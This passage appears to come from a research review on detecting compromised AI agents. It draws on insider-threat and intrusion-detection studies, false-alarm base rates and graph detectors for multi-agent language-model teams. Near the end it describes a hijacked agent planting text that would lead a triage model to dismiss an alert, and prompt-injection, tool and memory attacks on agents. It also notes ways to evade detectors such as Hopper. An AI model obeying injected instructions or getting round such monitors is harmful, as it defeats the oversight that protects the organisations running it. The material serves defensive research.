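| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% |
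| Hybrid multistep Markov | The order of longer runs of commands | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Sequence-Match | Whether the last ten commands resemble a past sequence | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | Whether the previous command predicts the next one | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The target false positive rate was 1% for every method except Sequence-Match and IPAM, and every method with that target exceeded it. This also makes the rows hard to compare. With thresholds adjusted to a 1% false positive rate, the best methods missed about 70% of the masquerade blocks. At a 5% false positive rate, they missed about 30%.

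Uniqueness was the best method between those two rates and the easiest to compute. It ignores the order of commands. Each use of a command that is new to the user adds 1 minus the share of the 50 users who have used it before. Familiar commands subtract from the total, and the score is the average over the block of 100 commands. The alarm threshold was 0.2319, so 24 uses of commands that nobody had used before would trigger an alarm if the other 76 commands left the total unchanged. A new command that 40 of the 50 users had already used would add only 0.2 per use. The method worked better because people's habits varied so much. Almost half of the commands in the training data were used by only one person.

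Detection also took time. At a false positive rate of 1%, most of the methods caught 15% to 30% of masquerades within the first 100 commands and 40% to 50% after about 1,000.

During the test, the detectors could update a user's profile with blocks that looked harmless. This improved Uniqueness but made Compression worse. Because Compression learned only from blocks with low scores, its model of normal behaviour narrowed and its threshold fell. Eventually, it began to flag a user's ordinary variation as a masquerade.

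Schonlau and colleagues were encouraged by how much command names alone revealed, but concluded that every method missed too many masquerades to be an organisation's only defence.

### Simulated employees

A malicious insider uses their own account and has legitimate access to much of what they steal or damage. Insiders are closer to a misaligned agent than network intruders are, except that many insiders behave normally for years before they turn malicious.

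Companies rarely share records of their employees, so most researchers use synthetic ones. *Bridging the Gap*, by Glasser and Lindauer, describes a set that the software company ExactData made with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT security team. It contains the logins, emails, web visits and file copies of a fictional company's staff, some of whom follow scripts for insider attacks. In one script, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company.

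*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 peer-reviewed studies that applied machine learning to the popular CERT data sets between 2013 and 2025, to identify biases in how researchers test their detectors.

Detectors often get nearly perfect scores on the CERT data. Researchers commonly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. *Dataset and Source Code*, the project page for a newer simulated data set called ChimeraLog, reports that existing detectors average an F1 of 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on ChimeraLog.

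The CERT data make detectors look better than they are, likely for a few reasons. The script above defines the insider by a sudden change of habit, which is what comparison with a baseline detects. A program generated the background activity, so it is also easier to model than real office life. And some detectors train on labelled insiders from the same data, so they can learn the script itself, which a company's next insider won't follow.

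Detectors score lower on ChimeraLog, so it is the harder test, but it is also a simulation. Chimera, the tool that generates it, is still at the research stage, according to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025).

### Invented insiders among real employees

*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) describes a more realistic test, which uses real employees' records and invents only the malicious insiders' actions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded tests of this kind at a company whose identity is secret. Monitoring software recorded the logins, emails, instant messages, file use, printing and web visits of about 5,500 employees, or roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team (security experts who play the attackers) wrote insider stories based on real cases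 and added the insiders' actions to the records of suitable employees.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports two months of results from a system called PRODIGAL. A red team simulated insider threats, and the researchers learned which activity was simulated only after they had produced their scores. In the main scenario, three employees conspire over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start their own company. In September 2012, the red team's actions appeared on 98 of more than 100,000 *user-days* (one employee's activity on one day).

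PRODIGAL calculates features such as how many files a person copies to removable drives and how many machines they log in to. It can compare each feature with the same employee's other days, with all employees on the same day, or with a peer group. An engineer who copies 200 files to a removable drive every evening would look unusual compared with the rest of the company but normal compared with their own history.

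The detector with the highest AUC that month learned to tell real user-days from fake ones. It made each fake by drawing every feature separately from the range of real values, so each value was plausible on its own but didn't fit with the others. It gave high anomaly scores to real user-days that looked like fakes. The table compares two versions of this detector with one that Senator and colleagues designed to find a leader who recruits coworkers to steal.

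| Detector | AUC | Red-team days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake, compared with own history | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Real or fake, compared with all employees that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Leader who recruits colleagues | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The detectors with higher AUCs are less useful to an analyst with limited time. The own-history version ranked most red-team days in the top few per cent but hardly any near the very top. An analyst who could read 500 user-days would have found three red-team days with it and 43 with the detector for recruiting leaders, which has the lowest AUC of the three.

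The leader detector had an advantage, though, because the red team's story happened to fit it. Senator and colleagues built the detector without knowing the story, but both groups drew on documented insider cases. Even then, the detector skipped 33 of the 98 days because they didn't match its assumptions. The conspirators had little need for unusual web activity, and a detector that looked for it scored 0.477, slightly worse than chance.

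Senator and colleagues also removed the 29 of their 83 features that varied least from day to day, and the AUC of the own-history detector fell from 0.970 to 0.793. A feature that seems uninformative alone can matter in combination with others, so an analyst who watches only a few obvious warning signs may miss the pattern.

### Sixteen months of PRODIGAL

A two-month test based mostly on one story can't show whether a detector works in general. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), Goldberg, Young and colleagues extended the test to 16 months, with 54 inserted cases based on 28 stories.

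No detector was consistently the best. One had the highest AUC in May 2013, at 0.97, but over the whole period its AUC averaged only 85% of that of PRODIGAL's combined score.

PRODIGAL builds its combined score by averaging selected detectors, without needing labelled insiders. It pools the user-days that each detector ranks in its top 1% and starts the average with the detector that agrees most closely with this pool. It then considers the other detectors, preferring those that differ most from the average so far, and keeps each one unless adding it makes the average agree less with the pool.

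Over the 16 months, the combined score's monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and was usually within about 5% of the best single detector's, even though the combination included the best detector in only four months. Combining several detectors with different weaknesses seems to have worked almost as well as knowing in advance which one to use.

Goldberg and colleagues also compared the combined score with the scenario detector that best matched each inserted story. The combined score had the lower AUC in only three cases. However, the scenario detectors often ranked a few matching user-days higher than the combined score ranked any, but did badly on the rest. This fits the September result for the leader detector. A detector that finds only part of a crime can still be useful if one strong lead is enough to start an investigation.

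In October 2012, for example, two separate groups of three people were conspiring. An analyst working down the best detector's ranking of about 150,000 user-days would have reached a member of one group at the 13th and a member of the other at the 17th. This is impressive, but Goldberg and colleagues could tell which detector was best only after learning who the conspirators were.

The test had two other weaknesses. Nobody knew whether any of the real employees were misbehaving, so Goldberg and colleagues could not calculate true precision or false alarm rates. If an employee ranked as highly suspicious really was stealing files, the test would have counted that ranking as an error. Each inserted case also lasted no more than a month, whereas CERT has found that about a third of known insider cases take longer. A slow insider would give a baseline more time to absorb the bad behaviour as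 normal.

### Intruders who move from machine to machine

Detecting an intruder's lateral movement is the closest older parallel to detecting rogue agents from their contacts, because the movement shows up as edges in a graph of logins.

In 2015, Alexander Kent released 58 days of records from the Los Alamos network, which a red team attacked during the recording. The dataset became the standard test for detectors of lateral movement. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, counts 702 malicious logins among about 370 million. Nearly all the malicious logins came from one machine, and all belonged to a single simulated intrusion, so the dataset tests detectors against only one attack.

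One of the most cited detectors is Euler, which Isaiah King and Howie Huang introduced in 2022. It splits login records into time windows and builds a graph from each. According to *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024), Euler combines a graph neural network, which captures the pattern of contacts within a window, with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one window to the next. Like other link prediction models, Euler gives each possible link a probability, so unlikely logins stand out.

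King and Huang reported an AUC of 0.991 for their detector, Euler, on the Los Alamos data. Larroche reran Euler with two other popular detectors and scored all three on every remote login in the test period.

| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, re-test | Average precision, original | Average precision, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 0.94 | 0.78 | Not reported | 0.00% |
| Euler | 0.991 | 0.980 | 5.23% | 0.02% |
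| Argus | 0.998 | 0.984 | 32.27% | 0.09% |

*Average precision* is a detector's precision averaged over all detection rates. Random guessing would score about 0.0002% on this data, so Euler does roughly 100 times better. But an average precision of 0.02% means roughly 5,000 alerts for each malicious login. The AUC barely changed because it does not depend on how rare the malicious logins are.

The original scores were higher partly because the researchers had left out many harmless logins. Euler's and Argus's tests included only logins that used NTLM, a Windows protocol that the red team happened to rely on. Pikachu's test randomly dropped some of the users the red team had not compromised. Leaving out harmless users removes false alarms, but a company under attack can't do this because it doesn't know which users are harmless.

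Larroche points out that a detector that misses half of an intruder's logins may still catch the intrusion, because one good alert can lead an analyst to the rest. Scoring every login separately may therefore understate how useful a detector is. The Los Alamos data can't show whether it does, because the data contain only one intrusion, so the share of intrusions caught can only be zero or 100%.

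Labels can distort results too. Larroche repeated the exercise on OpTC, a data set that DARPA released in 2020 with three red-team attacks on a simulated company network. OpTC doesn't label individual events, so some researchers had treated all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, about 25,000 connections. Larroche went through the logs and found 1,359 malicious connections, of which only 249 were lateral movement.

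Argus had a published AUC of 0.997 and an average precision of 81% on OpTC. In the re-test, these fell to 0.80 and 3.4% for malicious traffic of all kinds. For lateral movement alone, the three detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.53, which is about chance. The detectors did better on malicious traffic of all kinds because it includes noisier activity, such as scanning the network for targets.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), published two months after Larroche's paper, still credits detectors such as Pikachu with pushing F1 scores on the Los Alamos data into the upper 90s. It also reports large gains in average precision from a newer approach, which trains a general model on many networks before applying it to one. *CyberGFM* (2026) follows this approach using methods from language models. It treats random walks through the login graph as sentences, with machines and login details as the words. The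 model learns to fill in missing words, and then to predict which links are likely. Larroche did not re-test these newer models, so it's unclear how they would do under the stricter rules.

### Hopper and the path an attacker needs

Unusual logins are common in a large company because people return from holiday, take a turn on call or fix a machine they seldom use. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 15 months of logins at the file-storage company Dropbox, covering 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. Even after they removed routine traffic, alerting on every login between a pair with no recent history would have produced over 1,600 alerts a month.

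Their detector, Hopper, looks instead for a sequence of logins that does two things:

- It switches from one person's credentials to another's.
- It reaches a machine that the person who started the sequence doesn't normally use.

The reasoning is that an intruder moves through a network mainly to reach something the first victim could not, which usually requires stealing the credentials of a user with more access.

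Suppose an intruder takes over Alice's laptop and uses her account to log in to a shared server. Bob, a system administrator, has left his credentials there. The intruder steals them and logs in as Bob to a machine that controls everyone's passwords. The log of the last step shows only Bob's account connecting from a server he sometimes uses. Hopper has to trace that login back to Alice's account.

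Hopper does this by tracing each login backwards. It checks who had logged in to the machine that the login came from during the previous 24 hours, the longest a session at Dropbox could last. If only Alice had logged in to the server, she must have switched credentials to make the later login as Bob. Hopper then raises an alert if the path includes a machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days or so.

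If Bob had also logged in to the server that day, the last login might be his own. Hopper uses anomaly detection only for unclear cases like this. It measures three things:

- how often the rarest login before the possible switch has occurred in the past
- how often the rarest login from the switch onwards has occurred
- on how many past days any path has connected the first and last machines

For each measure, Hopper finds the share of past paths that were more common than this one, then multiplies the three shares to get a score. Shares of 99%, 98% and 95% would give a score of 0.92. The security team sets an alert budget for unclear paths, which was five a day in the main test. Hopper raises an alert if the path scores at least as high as one of the 150 most suspicious paths from the previous 30 days.

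### Hopper's results

Dropbox had no known cases of real lateral movement, so Ho and colleagues used one attack by the company's professional red team and 326 simulated ones. The simulated intruders started from 50 randomly chosen employees. Some spread as widely as possible, like ransomware, and others headed for a valuable server. Some also tried to avoid detection by using only connections that legitimate users had made before, or by stealing credentials only while the owner was active on the same machine.

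Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), with an average of nine false alarms a day over 13 months. It caught the red team's attack, an unclear case, and ranked it as the most suspicious path of that day. Ho and colleagues did not look at the red team's data until they had finished designing the detector.

Of the 18 attacks that Hopper missed, nine involved errors in the company's records, such as the wrong owner for a laptop. The other nine followed connections that legitimate users had made on at least three earlier days. Allowing 11 alerts a day instead of five would have caught those nine.

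Many of the false alarms had ordinary causes. About 40% of those from clear credential switches came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners at a remote office. Another common cause was several administrators using the same gateway machine, so Hopper couldn't determine whose session had led to a later login.

The simulated attacks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Ho and colleagues wrote the simulator and it relies on many of the same assumptions about intruders as Hopper. The simulated intruders collect other people's credentials as they go, and in two of the three kinds of attack they continue until they reach a high-value server or a machine the first victim couldn't access. An intruder with a different strategy might not produce the pattern Hopper is designed to detect. The red team provided a more independent test but carried out only one attack.

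Ho and colleagues describe some ways to evade Hopper. Malware could wait on a shared server for more than 24 hours, then act when another user logs in, so that the whole path appears to be that user's. Intruders also have less need to steal credentials at a company where most employees can already reach everything. If they don't steal any, Hopper has no switch of credentials to detect. Ho and colleagues say that such a company would gain more from tightening its permissions than from any detector.

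### What commercial products offer

Many companies buy behaviour monitoring rather than building it. *User and entity behaviour analytics* (UEBA) products learn what is normal for each account and machine, then flag departures. They typically track things such as login times, the machines and files an account uses, and how much data it moves. They compare this activity with the account's own history and with a peer group, then combine the differences into a risk score.

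PRODIGAL made the same kinds of comparison, so its results are some evidence that the approach can rank insiders highly. But Senator, Goldberg and their colleagues tested their own research system, and a commercial product may use different data, thresholds and models. Dropbox ran commercial security products during the Hopper study, and none found any real lateral movement. There may have been none to find, so we can't infer much about the products' accuracy from this.

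A vendor's detection rate means little without the number of false alarms and a description of the test. Euler and Argus both have published methods and code, yet changing which logins counted reduced their average precision by a factor of more than 200. A convincing outside test of a UEBA product would use attacks that the vendor hadn't seen, keep all the harmless activity in the records, and count how many alerts the product raised before it found each attack.

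### Why some systems did better

The clearest comparison comes from the Hopper study, because Ho and colleagues ran an older detector, SAL, on the same logins. SAL looks for rare logins that don't fit general patterns, such as engineers in New York connecting to machines in San Francisco. Hopper detected 94.5% of the attacks, while SAL detected 48% with about the same number of false alarms. When SAL was set to match Hopper's detection rate, it produced almost eight times as many false alarms.

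One simulated attack shows where the difference comes from. The intruder went from Alice's machine to a server she had used on four of the past 60 days, then used Bob's credentials to reach a management machine, a connection Bob had made on three of those days. Neither login was new, so SAL would have had to raise over 14,000 alerts in 13 months to catch this attack. Hopper detected it because Bob had not used the server in the previous 24 hours, so the login under his name must have come from someone else.

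Knowing what an attacker needs also helped PRODIGAL's detector for recruiting leaders rank so many red-team days near the top of its list. But such a detector works best on the crimes its designers imagined. PRODIGAL's combined score covered a wider range of scenarios but was a less precise guide to where to look first, so an organisation could reasonably run both.

Before running Hopper, Ho and colleagues also removed harmless traffic from about 30 recurring automated connections, which accounted for over 16 million logins. The security team reviewed the list before these were excluded. This filter uses only information that a company has before an attack, unlike dropping users who turned out not to be victims. An intruder using one of those connections would go unnoticed, but Dropbox accepted this risk because the accounts could do very little.

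A similar rule could apply to AI agents. In the example company, the purchasing agent might not be able to open the personnel database but could ask the ledger agent to query it. The ledger agent's request would look normal in the log, just as Bob's login did. A detector that traced the request back to the purchasing agent could flag it, because the purchasing agent had used another agent's permissions to get data it couldn't reach itself. The rule would not help if the ledger agent misused salary data it already had permission to read.

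## How many false alarms does it raise, and who has to read them?

On a typical day, nearly all of a company's AI agents do what their operators intended, so a detector with even a small false positive rate can raise so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find.

Suppose a large company scores 10,000 agents every day. An intruder controls one of them, and the detector has a 90% chance of flagging it. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless agents. Bayes' rule gives the precision, which here is the probability that a flagged agent really is compromised:

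Precision = (share compromised × detection rate) ÷ (share compromised × detection rate + share harmless × false positive rate)

This comes to (0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.9%. About 99 of every 100 alerts are false.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught every compromised agent, a 1% false positive rate would mean that about 99% of its alarms were false.

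The example may be optimistic, since it assumes that an intruder controls an agent every day of the year. If an intruder controlled an agent on only one day a year, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 365 false alarms for that incident. But a compromise that lasts a week gives the detector seven chances to catch it. A daily detection rate of only 30% would add up to 92% over the week if each day's result were independent, so the company could raise its threshold to reduce false alarms.

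Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson plotted as "low performers" all had false alarm rates at least ten times higher, although the published evidence on such detectors was thin.

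Axelsson also doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would already have stopped trusting the device at that rate. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

### How a high AUC can hide useless alerts

When only one agent is compromised, the AUC is the share of harmless agents that score below it. With 10,000 agents and an AUC of 0.99, about 100 harmless agents score higher than the compromised one, and an analyst working down the list would have to clear them all first. The detector would need an AUC of 0.9999 to rank the compromised agent second.

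Accuracy is even less informative. A detector that never raises an alarm is right about 9,999 of the 10,000 agents.

Detectors that watch activity inside computers provide real examples. They build a *provenance graph*, whose nodes are running programs (called processes), files and network connections, and whose edges are actions such as opening a file. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tests one such detector, Magic, on a recording called Trace. Magic's AUC was 0.997, but its average precision was 0.006. At the paper's alert threshold, it caught none of the malicious processes.

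*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested a detector called Kairos, which did better at finding the attack. It flagged 42 of 44 malicious nodes and had an AUC of 0.94. But it also flagged 2,821 harmless nodes, so only about one in 68 flagged nodes was malicious.

### Why security is a hard place to look for anomalies

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation but rarely in working intrusion detectors. One reason was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its past examples than at finding something new. Attacks are also rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and normal network traffic varies enormously, even within one organisation.

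Errors are also more harmful in security. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses little. Finally, unusual activity is often harmless, a problem that Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised researchers to choose a narrow target, understand the threat and find out what operators need, but didn't conclude that anomaly detection can't work.

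Hopper, with its narrow target and its nine false alarms a day at Dropbox, shows that this advice can pay off.

Later work has done less to address the variety of normal behaviour. Researchers often test detectors on recordings that DARPA made during staged attacks. Xiao and colleagues compared one set of these with data from a real computer. In the DARPA data, over 96% of processes had logs in which less than 20% of entries were unfamiliar. On the real computer, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and about a fifth had nothing but unfamiliar entries.

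Xiao and colleagues trained five detectors on one day of records from a computer whose activity kept changing, and ran them on the following week. There was no attack that week, but three of the detectors had false positive rates above 23%. About half of the false positives from two of them, Magic and Flash, involved activity that appeared only rarely in the training data. For example, one Windows program ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and every script was a false positive. Another false positive came from a user who downloaded many images during an online meeting.

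A longer training period might have helped with the rare activity, but no training period can cover what people do for the first time after it ends.

### What analysts say about false alarms

The people who read security alerts usually work in a *security operations centre*, a team that monitors an organisation's systems or those of its customers. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven such centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

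Analysts distinguished a *false alarm*, where no security event has occurred, from a *benign trigger*, where the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the event has a legitimate explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the "99%" were benign triggers, which may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a major problem.

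Several of the interviewees' examples would also be deviations from a contact baseline:

- One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had recently bought it.
- An analyst's team had been caught out by a customer with no traffic on Fridays, before they took local working hours into account.
- Another team spent time on a surge of network messages that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking staff sat next to them but knew nothing about it.

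In each case, the explanation was missing from the logs. A record of company acquisitions, working hours or newly installed software might have helped, but more data about contacts would not have.

The 99% figure is one analyst's estimate, and it is weak evidence about anomaly detection in particular. Most of the tools the interviewees discussed used fixed rules, and only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine learning. Most of the centres were also in the UK and in the security industry.

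In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed over four years of alerts from the network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The monitor raised 115 million alerts, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. The team didn't have to read them all, because from 2020 a router handled some automatically by blocking the source.

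About 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% had benign triggers. Failed attacks are awkward to count when measuring precision because the tool has correctly detected an attack, but an analyst looking for a compromised machine has nothing to fix.

Despite their huge number, the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in the same period. The alerts came from rules, so the figures show how many alerts analysts already face before a company adds an anomaly detector.

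Too many alerts can lead people to dismiss a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of the American retailer Target, whose new detection software flagged malware that intruders were using to steal customers' card details in 2013. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched this feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because automatic responses to false alarms could disrupt the business.

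Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports similar frustration in a survey of hundreds of security professionals, who said that false positives were causing burnout and letting real threats through. The survey came from Vectra, which sells threat detection software and so benefits if customers are unhappy with their current tools.

### How well do people judge the alerts?

People who read an alert can still make the wrong decision about it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a real problem. The employees made the correct decision 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification.

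Analysts also make mistakes, escalating some false alarms and dismissing some real ones. Suppose the company with 10,000 agents has analysts who are right 83% of the time about both real and false alarms. They would wrongly escalate 17 of every 100 false alarms. About 4% of the escalated cases would be real, compared with 0.9% of the alarms before anyone read them, so the people who receive the escalated cases would still find that nearly all were harmless.

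If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, 100 alerts take 25 hours, which is more than three people can work in an eight-hour day.

### What happened when researchers re-tested the detectors

Detectors that use provenance graphs are a useful comparison for monitoring AI agents because they also learn normal interactions and flag departures. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt eight leading provenance detectors in a common framework. It concluded that the systems were "not viable for practical deployment", although recent studies had reported nearly perfect results.

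Some studies labelled too many nodes as malicious. According to *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025), some counted every node within two steps of a known malicious node, and others counted everything that descended from one. A detector could then score well by flagging thousands of harmless nodes near the attack. When researchers checked the DARPA recordings by hand, they found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per data set, whereas earlier work had labelled thousands.

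The tests had other flaws. Researchers often tuned their own detector carefully but did not tune the detectors they compared it with. Some systems learned from the test data, which an operator would not have in advance. Results could also vary considerably between runs of the same system with the same settings.

Bilot and colleagues found that a simple neural network could match or beat more complex ones on five of seven DARPA data sets. Their network, Velox, converts file names, commands and network addresses into vectors, then predicts what kind of action connects two nodes. The larger its error, the higher the anomaly score. Unlike a graph neural network, Velox doesn't combine information from a node's neighbours.

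Some of the same researchers had designed Orthrus, which uses a graph neural network. In *ORTHRUS* (2025), Jiang, Bilot and colleagues focused on "quality of attribution", meaning how much effort an analyst needs to understand an alert and trace the attack. Bilot and Pasquier report that only Orthrus and Velox, both from the team that designed the test, detected all the attacks in one data set with high precision.

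In an outside check, Guerra and colleagues tested Velox, Orthrus and Magic, along with their own detector, Theseus, on four DARPA data sets. They used the same labels throughout and set each alert threshold before the test period, at the highest score that any harmless process received in separate validation data.

They also included an allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or file path did not appear in the training data. This is about as simple as checking an agent's contacts against a list of past ones to find new ones. The table gives F1, which combines precision and the detection rate. It also gives the highest AUC and the average precision of the detector that achieved that AUC.

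| Data set | F1, allowlist | Best F1, neural networks | Highest AUC | Average precision of that detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) | 0.842 (Orthrus) | 0.254 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) | 0.943 (Magic) | 0.003 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) | 0.997 (Magic) | 0.006 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) | 0.994 (Theseus) | 0.551 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four data sets, but it was not a good detector. Even on Theia, 82% of its alerts were false. An intruder could also avoid it by using only programs already on the computer.

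F1 may be too harsh a measure because it falls with every malicious process a detector misses, even though one real alert may be enough to start an investigation. On Cadets, Velox raised few alerts, but most were real, with a precision of 0.88. Bilot and colleagues prefer a score that gives credit for finding any part of each attack and reaches 1 if a detector finds every attack without false alarms. In Guerra and colleagues' test, Velox scored 0.87 on Cadets by this measure, but only 0.51 on Theia, 0.11 on Trace and 0.01 on FiveDirections.

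Theseus, which combines a graph neural network with an autoencoder, did much better on the Theia data set than the other neural networks did. Guerra and colleagues point out that Theia's records are the most complete. They included descriptive details such as commands and file paths 87% of the time, compared with 24% to 53% in the other data sets. With only four data sets, Guerra and colleagues could not show that the more complete records caused the difference. But a company monitoring its agents might gain more from recording what each contact was about than from buying a more complex model.

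Theseus's results also depended on its threshold. When Guerra and colleagues lowered the threshold by 40% on Theia, the F1 score rose to 0.62, with a false positive rate of only 0.03%. An operator could not have known to do this, because finding the better threshold required the test results.

Even these stricter tests may overstate how well the detectors work. Bilot and Pasquier note that the normal activity in the DARPA data is partly synthetic and the attacks are unusually conspicuous. Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on a real attack that hijacked cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.92 and averaged 0.61.

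### Ways to reduce the workload

The simplest remedy is an alert budget, a cap on the number of alerts, like the one Dropbox set for Hopper's unclear paths. This limits how many alerts people have to read, but not how many compromised agents they miss. With a budget of ten alerts a day, a compromised agent among 10,000 has to score in the top 0.1% for anyone to notice it.

In the test where Kairos raised 2,821 false alarms, Orthrus raised about three but flagged only one of the 44 malicious nodes. Bilot and Pasquier would accept this result, since they argue that a detector should keep false alarms low as long as it finds part of every attack. But in another of Xiao and colleagues' tests, based on a real case of data theft, Orthrus found none of the 16 malicious nodes and raised 16 false alarms.

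**Grouping alerts** lets an analyst deal with many at once. Suppose 60 of the company's 100 false alarms come from agents that have all started using one new supplier's ordering service. If the software presents these as one incident, the analyst has 41 items to investigate instead of 100.

Xiao and colleagues tested software with Nodlink, a detector that scores processes. The software grouped similar processes and treated those that occurred often as false positives. The false positive rate fell from about 25% to 10%. There were a third as many groups as false positives, so checking one process from each group would cut the work by two-thirds.

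A repetitive attack may look like a common false alarm. In the cryptocurrency attack, Nodlink flagged 27,329 malicious nodes that came from only 112 distinct programs or other entities. Grouping the alerts would spare an analyst from reading thousands about the same program, but a rule that dismisses frequent processes might discard the attack. A safer rule would group the alerts and keep each group until someone had checked an example from it.

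Another approach is to **require several signals** before raising an alert. The analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had more confidence in alarms that combined several sources. In theory, if two detectors err independently and each has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, requiring both to fire lowers the false positive rate to 0.01%. The company would then have one false alarm a day, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, but the detection rate would fall to 81%.

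But errors are often related. An unusual but legitimate task may lead an agent to contact a new service, send more messages than usual and write about an unfamiliar topic. If the second detector also fires on 30% of the first one's false alarms, the company still has 30 false alarms a day and precision is under 3%. Requiring a particular signal can also mean missing whole classes of attack. The supercomputing centre would have missed at least four of its 11 successful attacks if it had required a network alert.

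A company can also wait for further evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to responding to every signal or ignoring them all. But waiting may give an intruder more time to do damage.

Language models could read some of the alerts. Xiao and colleagues gave one an encoded command from the cryptocurrency attack. The model decoded it, recognised that it downloaded a known mining script, and identified the attacker's server. Analysts often have to look up this kind of context themselves. But the demonstration used a real attack, so it doesn't show how reliably a model would dismiss harmless alerts. *SoK* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes giving language models security knowledge to reduce the manual work that provenance detectors still require.

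The base-rate calculation applies to the language model too. If the model dismissed 95% of the company's 100 daily false alarms and kept 90% of the real alarms, five false alarms a day would remain and precision would be about 14%. Analysts could easily read that many, but the combined detection rate would be 81%.

An attacker might also be able to manipulate a triage model, because the model has to read text that the attacker may have written. If a hijacked purchasing agent queried the personnel database, and its messages contained instructions to treat the query as an approved audit, the model might dismiss the alert. A company could reduce this risk by checking any claimed approval against a separate record that the agent can't edit.

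## Can graph detectors find a compromised agent in a team of language-model agents?

Researchers have built several detectors for teams of language-model agents, and most follow the same design. Each agent is a node, and each channel that lets one agent read another's messages is an edge. A small language model converts the messages to vectors that represent their meaning. The detector uses the vectors and the edges to give each agent an anomaly score. If the detector flags an agent, the software removes that agent's edges so that its messages no longer reach the rest of the team.

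The tests are also similar. Usually, several agents answer the same quiz question, read each other's answers and answer again, for about three rounds. The experimenters compromise some of the agents, for example by instructing them to argue for a wrong answer, and measure how far the damage spreads.

### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attackers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, train a detector on conversations in which they already know which agents are compromised. After each round of a new conversation, G-Safeguard takes four steps:

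1. It makes a vector for each agent from everything the agent has written so far, and a vector for each edge from the messages that have passed along it.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector, using the vectors of the agents it hears from and of the edges that connect them.
3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The software removes the outgoing edges of the agents it flags. They can still read messages, but nobody reads theirs.

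The tests covered three ways of compromising an agent. *Prompt injection* changed the agent's instructions, a *tool attack* exploited the tools it used, and a *memory attack* planted false messages in its memory. Wang and colleagues arranged the agents in four layouts: a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, and a random graph.

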